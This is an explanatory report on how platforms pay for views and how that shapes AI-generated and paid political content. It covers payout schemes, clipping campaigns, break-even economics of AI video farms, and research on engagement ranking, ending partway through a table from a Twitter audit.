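# Engagement Payouts and AI-Generated Political Persuasion

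## How are people paid for views?

An engagement payout is money that a video or social platform pays an account holder based on the views, watch time, replies or advertising revenue their posts generate. The YouTube Partner Program, the oldest of the large schemes, is almost 20 years old and has more than 3 million creators by YouTube's count. Facebook, TikTok and X run their own versions. "Creator" is the industry's word for anyone who posts, including both film-makers with studios and content farms, which publish large volumes of cheaply made material to earn money from the traffic.

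Generative AI has made it very cheap to script, narrate and illustrate a video, and feeds have filled with AI slop, the common name for low-quality AI-generated material made in bulk. Some of it is political. A synthetic channel, whose scripts, narration and images come mostly from AI, can publish partisan commentary every day without employing a journalist. Its owner doesn't have to care who wins an election, but does need a way to make money from views.

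### From advertiser to creator

Advertisers on YouTube buy impressions, each of which is one showing of an advertisement. CPM (cost per mille, where "mille" is Latin for "thousand") is the price of a thousand impressions. RPM (revenue per mille) is what the creator receives per thousand views of the video, after YouTube takes its share.

YouTube's help page *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives an example. A video gets 5,000 views, of which 1,000 include one advertisement, 500 include two, and 3,500 include none, for a total of 2,000 ad impressions. If advertisers paid $7 in total, the CPM is $7 ÷ 2,000 × 1,000, or $3.50.

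The example ends there, on the advertiser's side, but it is easy to carry through. On ordinary videos YouTube pays the creator 55% of net advertising revenue. If the whole $7 counts as net revenue, the creator gets $3.85, and over 5,000 views that is an RPM of $0.77. Put as a formula:

RPM from advertising = CPM × impressions per view × creator's share = $3.50 × 0.4 × 0.55 = $0.77

Anyone who mistook the CPM for the creator's income would overstate it here by a factor of about four and a half. (The RPM in YouTube's own statistics also includes subscription money and viewers' tips, so it can run higher than this formula gives.)

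Two of the three terms depend on who is watching. A view may carry no advertisement because the video breaks the rules on what is suitable for advertisers, or because no advertiser wants to reach that viewer. The CPM also varies by season and by the viewer's country, so a person in a poor country who attracts viewers in a rich one can earn at the rich country's prices.

### The four platform schemes

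Each platform sets conditions, known as monetisation eligibility, that an account or post must meet before it earns anything. On YouTube, until the end of January 2027, a new channel needs 1,000 subscribers plus either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past 12 months or 10 million views in the past 90 days on Shorts, the platform's short vertical videos. Once a channel reaches the threshold, YouTube's automated systems and human reviewers examine it as a whole, which typically takes about a month. A rejected applicant can appeal within 21 days or apply again after 30. YouTube can later demonetise a channel that breaks the rules, which means the channel loses its eligibility but stays online. YouTube reserves the right to run advertisements on videos from channels outside its monetisation programme and keep the money, so it may still earn money from a video after demonetisation ends the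 creator's income from it.

NewscastStudio's *YouTube tightens Partner Program requirements, raises bar for Shorts monetization* (August 2026) reports that from 1 February 2027 new applicants will need 8,000 watch hours or 20 million Shorts views, as well as the 1,000 subscribers already required. Existing members will keep their place in the programme, but any channel, new or existing, will need 10 million qualified Shorts views over 90 days to earn Shorts revenue in a given month. This could matter a good deal to content farms, because twenty member channels with a million such views each would earn nothing from the Shorts pool, while a single channel with all 20 million would still be paid.

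YouTube pools advertising revenue from Shorts because the advertisements run between videos in the feed rather than being attached to a particular video. In YouTube's example, Shorts in one country get 100 million views in a month and the feed earns £100,000 from advertising, of which £10,000 goes to music licensing. A creator whose Short drew 1 million of the views has 1% of the total, so YouTube allocates £900 to that creator and pays out 45% of it, which is £405, or about 40p per thousand views. Because the revenue is pooled, each creator's rate depends on everyone else's output. If many cheaply made Shorts add views without adding advertising revenue, the payment per view falls for all creators.

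Creators earn money in a similar way from subscribers who pay to avoid advertisements. YouTube puts 30% of its net revenue from Premium subscriptions into a pool, divides it according to what subscribers watched, and pays creators 55% of their allocation for long videos and 45% for Shorts.

Facebook pays for more kinds of post. Its parent company, Meta, put its 2025 payments to creators at nearly $3 billion, up 35% from the year before, according to Tubefilter's *Hey creators, Meta really wants to pay you $3,000*. Of that, 60% went to Reels, the short-video format. The rest went to stories, photos and text posts, so a Facebook page can earn money from just a picture and a caption.

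Meta's main scheme, Facebook Content Monetization, ordinarily requires accounts to meet criteria such as a minimum follower count and to complete a waiting period. In 2026 Meta introduced a faster route, Creator Fast Track, for people who already have an audience elsewhere. People with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube get $1,000 a month for three months, and those with more than a million get $3,000 a month. Both groups enter the main scheme immediately. To receive the bonus, they must post at least 15 Reels in each 30-day period, on ten or more different days, and reposts of their own old videos count. The bonus therefore depends on a posting schedule, and Meta expects lasting income to come from the main scheme.

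TikTok's original Creator Fund paid $0.02 to $0.04 per thousand views in the United States, Britain and five other countries, or $20 to $40 per million, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land. Its successor, the Creator Rewards Program, launched in 2024 and at launch paid only for original videos longer than a minute. Daily Dot reported around that time that creators had to be at least 18 and have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days to join, though TikTok may have changed those thresholds since. The program counts "qualified views" and shows creators their own RPM (revenue per thousand views) on a dashboard, though critics had long complained that they could not tell how TikTok calculated payouts.

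X, formerly Twitter, replaced its Creator Revenue Sharing scheme in the late summer of 2026. The old scheme paid verified users when other verified accounts engaged with their posts. It stopped taking members on 7 August and stopped accruing earnings on 7 September, according to *Original Content Rewards Program*, X's help page for the new scheme. The new scheme opened on 8 August, according to the creator newsletter Roo, but members of the old one could not apply until 8 September at the earliest. Payouts that accounts earned on X before August 2026 came under the old rules.

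X now counts a view only if it comes from a Premium subscriber, on the Home Timeline, with at least half of the post visible, and it counts each viewer once, according to Net Influencer's *X Details Eligibility Rules for New Original Content Rewards Program*. Views from free accounts therefore earn the author nothing, even if there are millions of them. Roo reports that creators need 500 verified followers and 500,000 eligible views in 90 days to qualify, and that payouts are made every two weeks. According to OpenTweet (2026), a company that sells services to people who post on X, replies don't count towards the view total, and creators must have a Premium subscription or higher.

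### Clients who buy views directly

App companies and political groups can also pay by the view. They can bypass the advertising system and pay account holders to post material that looks like any other user's posts. In clipping, posters cut short videos from longer footage, upload them to their own accounts and collect a fee from the client per thousand views. In a user-generated-content (UGC) campaign, the client hires people to film themselves as though they were ordinary customers sharing a story.

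Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, analysed more than half a dozen large UGC campaigns in February 2026. Together they had drawn more than 2 billion views in roughly 12 months, mostly on TikTok. Indicator chose which campaigns to examine, so this figure is only a minimum for this kind of marketing.

A company recruits anywhere from a handful of people to several dozen, has them open new accounts, and pays them to post hundreds or thousands of videos in the hope that TikTok's recommendation system will promote some of them. Tea, a dating-safety app for women, had at least a dozen accounts that only promoted it. On one of them, a professional creator from Miami posted close to 300 videos over about eight months, repeatedly announcing that she was leaving her unfaithful husband the next day. That account got more than 60 million views. The Tea accounts that Indicator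 reviewed used neither the "Paid promotion" label that TikTok requires nor the disclosure that the US Federal Trade Commission asks for. In a separate campaign for Jenni, an AI study app, Indicator found that recruiters had promised young creators cash bonuses for viral videos, so part of their pay increased with views.

Political groups have taken up both techniques. The best-known clipping case is "Elephant Clipping", which The Atlantic exposed in September 2026. According to Levy's (2026) summary for Democratic readers, *What can the left learn from the pro-GOP clipping operation?*, the operation was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on pro-Republican clips and had gathered billions of views. Clippers could post anything "positively framed" as conservative and pro-Republican. In a passage of the Atlantic article that JamesWNeal (2026) quoted on Mastodon, a young man in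 Riga, Latvia, tells prospective clippers that they can "literally make 100k a month". This is a recruiter's claim and not evidence of what anyone earned, but it does show that the pitch was aimed at people who needed money, whatever their country or politics.

Democrats have benefited as well. In August 2026, at least 36 clips supporting Haley Stevens, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, appeared on X, Facebook, Threads and Instagram and drew millions of views. People outside the United States received $1 to $5 per thousand views for sharing them, and researchers traced most of the accounts to India, according to EconoTimes' *Paid Sharing of Haley Stevens Clips Drew Millions of Views* (2026), which relayed a New York Times investigation. EconoTimes does not identify who paid, so the case is not evidence that Stevens's campaign did.

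Those rates are high by platform standards. Even the lowest, $1, is 25 times the best rate of TikTok's old Creator Fund. The client also sets its own conditions. A clipping client may want unedited clips of other people's films and programmes, which YouTube refuses to pay for, and posters can earn from the client before they have 1,000 subscribers.

Other political clients pay a flat fee per post regardless of how many people watch, so the fee is not an engagement payout. Bensinger and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* that a progressive group paid more than 100 creators up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One creator posed as "Drew", a young man struggling with grocery bills near Dallas. He admitted that he did not live in Texas after one of his videos had reached nearly 3 million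 views.

Political influencers willing to hide payments seem easy to find. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers. The firm offered up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video backing a congressional candidate, provided the influencer hid the payment. Five declined and 21 expressed interest without objecting to the condition, according to the extract from NewsGuard's findings in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). Those who expressed interest might not have gone on to publish a video.

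### Attention, persuasion and motive

All of these arrangements measure engagement, meaning attention or reaction, and none measures persuasion, meaning a change in what someone believes or does. X requires only that half of a post appear on a screen, and a clipper's fee depends on the view count. A viewer who watches a video in disgust can therefore earn the account as much as one who is persuaded by it. Clients who buy political clips presumably want persuasion, but they are paying for views, and the two are easy to confuse. Levy urges Democrats to copy clipping as a form of "always-on" persuasion, but the evidence he offers for its success is spending and view counts.

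Political content made for profit also differs from propaganda in which way the money moves. *Manufacturing the Great Replacement* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) documented an anti-Muslim campaign that paid Meta and Google to show its advertisements. The "Great Replacement" is a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants. According to *Revealed* (Jones, 2026), the advertisements ran in Britain before the 2024 election and for two years afterwards. Jones traces the campaign to Israel, but that attribution is his own. New Knowledge analysed for the US Senate's intelligence committee how Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted Americans from 2014 to 2017. The agency relied heavily on ordinary posts, but its funding came from its backers and did not depend on a share of advertising revenue.

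An operation's methods are a poor guide to whether it is run for money or for political ends. Phil Howard and Sam Woolley of Oxford define computational propaganda as the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to spread misleading information on purpose, according to The Yale Review's *Computational Propaganda*. A content farm that knowingly posts falsehoods for advertising money also fits that definition. So does much coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the platforms' term for one operator coordinating several accounts that pose as independent. A more useful test is what would make the operator stop. A content farm has no reason to continue once its income falls below its costs, but a state agency may still have one. Clipping mixes the two motives, because the client has a political aim and the poster in India may want only the fee.

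People published political content for profit well before generative AI. In November 2016, Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News reported that people in Veles, a Macedonian town of about 45,000, had launched at least 140 websites about American politics. Many of the owners were teenagers or young men. They posted links on Facebook to draw Americans to the sites and earned money from the advertisements there. Facebook itself did not pay them. The owners told the reporters that they did not care about Donald Trump. Some had tried material for supporters of Bernie Sanders and found that nothing spread on Facebook as well as pro-Trump stories, many of them false. They copied or lightly reworked most of their posts from fringe and right-wing American sites and added more sensational headlines.

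## When does mass-producing AI video make a profit?

The site owners in Veles still had to find articles and rework them by hand. An operator today can leave the script, the voice and the pictures to software, so each video costs less and the business can survive more failures. How many it can survive follows from a short formula:

Profit per video = (views × RPM ÷ 1,000) − production cost

Take a presenter who costs $26 a video, the fee that one network of political YouTube channels advertised, according to Tani's *Paid actors, AI writing* (2026), and assume an RPM of $4. The video covers the presenter's fee at 6,500 views. One of the network's videos drew more than 474,000 views, which at $4 per thousand comes to $1,896. (Tani does not report what that particular presenter earned. The $26 also leaves out scripts, editing and software, so it is a low figure for the full cost.)

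Most videos do much worse than that. Suppose one in 50 gets 474,000 views and the other 49 earn nothing. The 50 videos cost $1,300 and the one hit brings in $1,896, so the operator still makes $596. Profit depends on the average number of views per video, which here is 9,480, above the break-even point of 6,500.

Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, told NPR (2025) that the point of AI slop is to "win the algorithmic lottery". To break even, an operator needs a hit rate equal to the cost of a video divided by what a hit earns. If a video costs $26 and a hit earns $1,896, that rate is about 1.4%, or one hit in every 73 videos. If software replaces the presenter and the cost falls to $1, the required rate is 26 times lower, at about 0.05%, or one hit in every 1,896 videos.

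Making more videos also reduces the role of luck. If the true hit rate is one in 50 and each video's result is independent of the others, 36% of operators who make 50 videos will get no hit and lose the whole $1,300. An operator who makes 500 has about a 13% chance of losing money. The actual risk is probably higher, because videos on the same channel share an audience and a standing in the recommendation system, so their results are not independent.

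### What a thousand views of political video earns

The $4 was an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The best available figures come from AIR Media-Tech's *How Much Does YouTube Really Pay in 2026?* (2026). AIR, which sells services to creators, took the numbers from the private YouTube dashboards of 300 channels it works with. The median RPM was $2.30 across all subjects and $2.60 for news and politics, where the middle half of channels fell between $1.79 and $3.62. The news and politics figures are rough because the sample had fewer than ten such channels.

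At $2.60, the batch of 50 loses $68. It breaks even at about $2.74, so an ordinary difference between two news channels determines whether the same 50 videos make money.

An American audience should raise the rate. OutlierKit's *YouTube News Channel RPM*, a page from a company that sells YouTube research tools, gives $5 to $13 per thousand views for news channels with viewers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and often $1 to $3 for a globally mixed audience. An internal dashboard from the network that advertised the $26 fee showed that one channel's audience was 85% American, so that channel's RPM may well have been above AIR's median. But OutlierKit took the higher range from another company's estimates. Its writer Aditi (2026) points out in *YouTube RPM Benchmarks by Niche* that no outside tool can measure another channel's RPM, and that the published tables rely on self-reported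 figures or models built from advertising prices.

The table applies the same assumptions (one video in 50 gets 474,000 views, the rest earn nothing) to each of these rates.

| RPM | Where the rate comes from | Views to recover $26 | Result for 50 videos at $26 | Hit rate needed at $26 | Hit rate needed at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.79 | AIR Media-Tech, lower quarter of news channels | 14,500 | −$452 | 3.1% | 0.12% |
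| $2.60 | AIR Media-Tech, median news channel | 10,000 | −$68 | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| $3.62 | AIR Media-Tech, upper quarter of news channels | 7,200 | +$416 | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| $4.00 | Assumed in the example | 6,500 | +$596 | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| $5.00 | OutlierKit, low end for rich countries | 5,200 | +$1,070 | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| $13.00 | OutlierKit, high end for rich countries | 2,000 | +$4,862 | 0.4% | 0.02% |

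Replacing the presenter cuts the required hit rate by a factor of 26, as the two right-hand columns show, while going from the worst RPM to the best cuts it by a factor of only seven. When each video costs $1, the RPM has little effect on whether the operator makes a profit.

Making a profit on Shorts is harder. At 50 cents per thousand views, roughly the rate implied by YouTube's example of the Shorts pool, a $26 video would need 52,000 views to break even. Hiring a presenter makes little sense for Shorts, but a fully synthetic video might be worth making.

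### When everyone's costs fall

The analysis above assumes that the hit rate stays fixed as costs fall, which overstates the operator's likely profit. Competitors' costs fall too, so more videos compete for the same amount of viewing time.

*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports that after the model Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, people began asking it to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. Zou's team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video. It can now make three to five a day if Zou checks each one, or about twenty if nobody checks and the videos only have to look good. These figures come from one team, but the unchecked rate is a hundredfold increase, so the gain would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

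The dilution that threatens YouTube's Shorts pool already happened in TikTok's old Creator Fund, which paid out a fixed sum. Zou and Xu cite a well-known creator who said his rate fell from about 5 cents per thousand views to 2.5 cents as more people joined. Creators of long YouTube videos do not share a pool of advertising money, so added competition would mainly reduce their views per video and leave RPM roughly unchanged.

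*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that AI-made videos get fewer views each. It uses a year of data from one section of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They matched 2,497 creators who had adopted the platform's AI video tool with similar creators who had not. Over two months, the AI users posted more videos (a median difference of four) but got about the same total views. Among matched individual videos, the AI-made ones were shown to fewer people and stopped spreading about two days sooner. On days after the supply of AI videos rose, the platform showed the typical new AI video to fewer people, and a larger share of new AI videos was shown ten times or fewer.

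The study covered a section for local-interest material and counted only videos made with the platform's own tool, so the size of the effects may not carry over to political video on YouTube. One would expect the same direction wherever viewers watch AI videos for less time and the recommendation system responds to that. AI users had to post more videos to maintain their audience, which is worthwhile when an extra video costs almost nothing but not when each one needs a $26 presenter.

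Low-cost producers do gain one advantage as the supply of videos grows. Platforms commonly test a new video on a small group of viewers and promote it if the group responds well. Zou and Xu built a simple model of this process in which the total number of test views is fixed. Good videos make up almost all of the top tier until supply has tripled. When supply has grown tenfold, they make up only about 12%, because each video gets too few test viewers for the platform to tell good from bad. The parameters are illustrative, not measured from any platform. But if the mechanism is right, success becomes more random as supply grows, which favours the producers who upload the most videos.

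### Losing channels and starting again

Platforms sometimes remove channels or cut off their income, and a replacement has to qualify for payment from the beginning. This can go into the formula as an addition to the production cost. Let *c* be the cost of a video, *q* the chance of losing a channel in any month, and *m* the number of months a new channel must publish before it is paid. If output is steady, then:

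Effective cost per paid video = c × (1 + q × m)

The video-software company Kapwing used data from October 2025 to list the largest AI slop channels on YouTube. By late January 2026, 16 of the 100 with the most subscribers had disappeared or lost all their videos, according to GizChina's *YouTube Removes Major "AI Slop" Channels After Study Reveals Billions of Views* (2026). Over about three months, that gives a rough value for *q* of between 5% and 6% a month, and a channel facing that risk would last about a year and a half on average. These channels were very large and had just received bad publicity, so the rate for an obscure channel could be quite different.

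If a replacement takes three months to start earning, including about a month for YouTube's review, the effective cost of the $26 video rises to a little over $30. The break-even point rises from 6,500 views to about 7,600, and the profit on the batch of 50 falls from $596 to about $375. The batch is still profitable at this rate of removal, and the monthly risk would have to reach about 15% to wipe out the profit in the example.

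Cheap production makes the unpaid wait even less of a deterrent. A channel that posts 30 videos a month spends $2,340 on presenters during three unpaid months, but only $90 if each video costs $1 to make.

The formula leaves out the income a successful channel would have kept earning from its old videos and subscribers. For a big channel, that is the main loss. Net Influencer put the estimated revenue of the 16 lost channels at $9.8 million a year, or around $600,000 each. The waiting time also depends on the platform's rules. YouTube's higher entry thresholds should lengthen it for new channels from February 2027. TikTok's requirement of 100,000 views in 30 days still applied in August 2026, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026). A single lucky video can get that many views.

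An operator can shorten the wait by having other channels ready before losing the first, which is one reason to hold many. The founder of the company behind the $26 offer wrote on X, "I lost 95% of my channels in January", and told followers that the business was diversified enough to survive. He also reported running more than 106 YouTube accounts in April, aiming for 300 by May, and said his AI systems created an average of two channels a day. At that pace he could open a hundred replacements in 50 days, though each would still have to qualify for payment. He is selling a service, so he has a reason to exaggerate. If he did lose 95% of his channels, however, holding many offers limited protection, because a platform that recognises one channel's template can remove all the channels that share it. Spreading accounts over several platforms gives better protection.

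Another reason is that a channel's old failures may reduce views on its new videos. AIR Media-Tech found that gaming and education channels with more than 1,000 videos get 11 to 18 times fewer views on new uploads than channels with fewer than 50. AIR's explanation is that weak videos accumulate and narrow the audience. The larger channels may simply be old and past their peak, but an operator who believes AIR's explanation will put the next experiment on a new channel.

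### How operators in China work

The fullest account of how makers of AI video work comes from fieldwork in China between 2023 and 2025, led by Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarises the study. The researchers describe the videos as "disposable experiments". Operators look for material that has already gone viral, work out a formula for it, and test a few versions before producing in bulk. They drop whatever fails and run several accounts across platforms.

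The worked example assumed that each of an operator's 50 videos had the same chance of being a hit, but testing improves those odds. An operator who makes three videos in each of five formats, then makes the remaining 35 in the format that did best, will usually have a higher hit rate for the same money. Nobody needs to understand why the format works.

In a 2024 article, Tang and Wikström, two of the QUT researchers, described what operators call an "account matrix", a set of several or even dozens of accounts, each aimed at viewers in a different country. One creator took popular videos from Douyin, the mainland Chinese version of TikTok, added an AI translation and posted them on TikTok. Others muted the original and added AI narration in languages such as French, Indonesian and Swedish. The results were clumsy but often drew hundreds of thousands of views. The operator pays only for the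 translation, and the video is likelier to be a hit because it has already succeeded once.

### Wages and exchange rates

The formula leaves out the operator's own time. If each of the 50 videos takes an hour of work, the $596 profit comes to about $12 an hour. That isn't worthwhile for someone who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, but it is six times what someone whose alternative pays $2 an hour would otherwise earn. For that person, even the much smaller profits at a lower RPM may be worth having.

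Advertising rates depend on the viewer's country, so someone mass-producing AI video earns most from an audience in a rich country, and that country's political news is one way to attract it. In *Hate for profit* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, documented a commercial network in Sri Lanka that made money from anti-migrant material aimed at Britain. The pattern predates the current tools. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, Koebler (2024) found that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images. They had learned to make them from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on the messaging app Telegram.

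Exchange rates add to the gap. If an operator's currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, a $600 payout buys 25% more of that currency, and local rents and wages usually take time to catch up.

The people Tang and Wikström interviewed fit this description. Many of those taking one paid course in AI video were housewives, unemployed people and college students. One creator said that some of them also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street. Another, a stay-at-home mother, said that making AI videos was more pleasant than driving or delivering food, and cost almost nothing. A Chinese influencer said that the domestic short-video market was nearly saturated, so anyone who wanted traffic had to look overseas.

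### What operators have actually earned

Some of the Chinese creators told the QUT team that they made between A$2,700 and A$7,000 a month, and a typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week. If the creators who earned these amounts also produced videos at that rate, each video brought in about A$12 to A$32. Even the higher figure is less than the US$26 presenter's fee, so a business like theirs can make a profit only if software does nearly all the work.

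Tang and Wikström also interviewed Xiaonan, who took up AI video after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. During a live-streamed tutorial with over 1,000 viewers, he said he had earned more than US$5,500 from TikTok in July 2024. The figure may be accurate, but he was also advertising, since he sells classes and access to a group where he shares his prompts.

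The best-documented individual case is Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old American profiled in Fortune by Roytburg (2025) in *This 22-year-old college dropout*. The profile describes no political channels. The most lucrative channel publishes six-hour history documentaries for people to fall asleep to. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produces the scripts and visuals, and the narration is in a synthetic British voice. Such a video can cost as little as $60. Davis said his whole network brought in $40,000 to $60,000 a month and cost about $6,500 to run, mostly in salaries for small teams.

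Fortune reviewed screenshots of Davis's analytics dashboards and recent payout records from AdSense, the Google system that pays YouTube creators, and concluded that he was making about $700,000 a year in revenue before costs. The cost figures come from Davis himself. He also offers a course, and his business partner built the software that makes the videos.

Davis said that the network averaged about 2 million views a day, or some 60 million a month, which implies roughly $0.70 to $1 per thousand views. That is well below AIR's overall median of $2.30, but he makes up for the low rate with a large number of views. The rate is probably low because his portfolio includes Minecraft channels for children, and AIR's median for children's content is $0.33.

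Davis does not expect this to last. Scores of copycats appeared within days after he posted a promotional video showing how he made the sleep documentaries, which he called the biggest mistake of his career. He also described a Second World War channel, apparently run by a student, that posted every other day until a media company noticed the subject and began uploading three times a day. He estimated that individuals have until about 2027 to make meaningful money from long AI videos before companies with more capital take over.

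Kapwing's estimate for the industry is larger and much less certain. The company looked at 15,000 channels, the top 100 in every country, and found 278 that showed nothing but AI slop. Down (2025) reported in the Guardian article *Going down the tubes* that these channels had more than 63 billion views and brought in an estimated $117 million a year. According to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, the revenue figures are midpoints of the ranges on Social Blade, a site that estimates income by applying an average rate to a channel's views over a year. Kapwing did not see the channels' financial records, and it writes that they may be earning such sums "if they're monetizing".

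Dividing the $117 million by the 63 billion views would not give a meaningful RPM, because the views are a running total for each channel and the income is for one year. The average of about $420,000 per channel doesn't describe a typical channel either, because Kapwing's estimate for the top earner, an Indian channel about a monkey, is $4.25 million. The estimate does show that synthetic channels can reach the top of national rankings, which matters more than the dollar figure.

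Nearly all these numbers come from people who succeeded. Kapwing began with the most popular channels in each country, Fortune profiled a man because he was rich, and people who sell courses have an incentive to publish their good months. None of these accounts include someone who made 50 videos and gave up. Even among AIR's 300 clients, who were all eligible for payment and had at least 10,000 subscribers, the top tenth received 58% of the advertising revenue and the bottom half shared 4%. A 2018 analysis of YouTube that Zou and Xu cite found that about 96.5% of creators who wanted to live on advertising could not reach the American poverty line.

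*How to Build a Faceless YouTube Channel When You Have Zero Tolerance* (Karo and Rusnok, 2026) describes one failure. For three and a half weeks, Daniel Rusnok, a software engineer who sells a video tool, let AI choose the subjects and make the videos for a YouTube channel, with nobody checking them. The channel published 42 Shorts, which drew 1,609 views and five subscribers, and it earned nothing. Rusnok had set it up as an example of how not to do it, so it is hardly a fair test of the method. But even at the generous rate of $4 per thousand views, its views would have been worth only $6.44, and a second channel, whose storyboards he approved himself, also earned nothing.

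## Why does payment by the view favour divisive and false political content?

An operator who needs one hit in every few hundred videos still has to choose their subject. The site owners in Veles settled on pro-Trump stories because those spread best on Facebook. Facebook's ranking may have promoted them more, or Trump's supporters may have wanted such stories more. Either way, advertising money gave the owners a reason to keep making whatever spread.

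Ranking, audience taste and payment are separate causes, so removing one leaves the other two in place. If a platform stopped paying for views, its feed would still favour posts that get a reaction, and changing the feed would not stop partisans from looking for partisan material.

### The work that earns nothing

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when a job has several parts and pay depends on only one. They start from a dispute about paying schoolteachers according to test scores. Critics argue that teachers paid this way will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

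In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks and receives a fixed sum plus a rate for each result the employer can measure. The main results assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. A platform can count views easily but cannot easily measure accuracy. Suppose that the RPM is $4 and that a poster has an hour to spare:

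An hour on a more alarming headline: 2,000 extra views × $4 ÷ 1,000 = $8.00

An hour on checking the facts: 100 extra views × $4 ÷ 1,000 = $0.40

The view counts are invented, but they show how the size of the payment matters even for an honest person. Suppose someone gets $5 worth of satisfaction from spending an hour getting the story right. At an RPM of $4, checking the facts is worth $5.40 to them, including that satisfaction, and the headline is worth $8, so they write the headline. At an RPM of $1, checking is worth $5.10 and the headline $2, so they check the facts.

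The argument assumes that careful checking attracts fewer viewers than an alarming headline, and we cannot establish this from theory alone. If checking attracted as many viewers, payment by the view would reward both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one of a worker's tasks, the weaker the incentive should be on the task that can be measured. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer has a good measure of output. They note that a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. A platform would struggle to copy the reporter's contract, because it doesn't choose who posts and a flat fee per post would reward whoever posted most. It also has less reason to try, because the employer in the model suffers when workers neglect the unpaid task, whereas a platform earns advertising money from a misleading video and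 much of the harm falls on other people.

The alternative is to attach money to accuracy. In 2023 Elon Musk said that X would stop sharing revenue on posts containing misinformation, to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says X (Twitter) Will Disable Ad Revenue Sharing*. Such a rule can only penalise falsehoods that somebody catches. (Developers who train a language model on audience approval have a similar measurement problem.)

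### Clickbait and quality

Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher is not competing for an audience, but posters are. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model that competition. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much to invest in quality, which viewers like, and how much to use tricks such as clickbait or outrage, which they dislike. Both raise engagement. In the simplest version:

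Engagement = quality + tricks

Creator's cost = quality + *g* × tricks

Viewer's benefit = quality − (tricks ÷ *t*) + *a*

Here *g* is the cost of tricks relative to quality and is always below 1, *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and *a* is what a viewer gets from an item made with no effort. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item among those with a benefit of at least zero. That item's creator earns a fixed amount, such as $1, while the other creators earn nothing but still bear their costs.

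Creators invest in quality because viewers will otherwise leave. Suppose *t* is 1 and *a* is 0, so viewers accept at most one unit of tricks for each unit of quality. If tricks are free, a creator who spends $1 buys one unit of quality and adds one unit of tricks. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the same dollar buys two-thirds of a unit of each. Quality is lower, but the engagement score is 1.33, compared with 1 if the creator spends the whole dollar on quality.

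Quality therefore falls as tricks take more effort, the opposite of what most people would guess. Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

They compare this with an ideal platform that ranks by quality alone, where creators would use no tricks and spend the whole dollar on quality. If all viewers have the same tolerance, engagement ranking produces as much quality as the ideal platform only when tricks cost nothing. Even then, viewers gain nothing from the extra quality, because creators add tricks until the viewers' benefit is back to zero. When *a* is positive, these viewers would be better off with items picked at random.

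When viewers differ in tolerance, quality can fall even if tricks are free. Each creator aims at one group and invests less because the audience is smaller. The paper constructs cases with *N* groups in which the average quality people consume is at most 1/*N*, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. These cases show what can happen and are not estimates for any platform, but political audiences surely do differ in how much outrage they will tolerate.

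Creators earn the same amount per recommendation in every version of the model. Payment gives them a reason to compete, and the ranking determines whether they compete through quality or clickbait. A platform that could rank by quality could in principle pay by the view without getting clickbait, but platforms usually cannot observe quality well enough to do so.

False stories are harder to discourage than clickbait. In the model, viewers can judge an item correctly before choosing it, which is an acknowledged simplification. People who click on clickbait are disappointed and may leave, but people who believe a false story don't have that reason to leave, so the threat of losing viewers does little to protect accuracy.

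The model also predicts that tricks and quality tend to appear together, since creators need quality to make the tricks tolerable. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with tweet ratings from 1,730 Twitter users, using "favourites" as the measure of quality. Angrier political tweets had more favourites, but the correlation was weak (0.09 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.14 in the chronological one). Favourites are also a doubtful measure of quality, because they are themselves a form of engagement and people may favourite a tweet because it is angry.

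### Ranking and hostility on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) is the most informative audit of a real ranking algorithm. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

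The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings in the chronological list varied.

| Participants' rating | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
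| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's feeling towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

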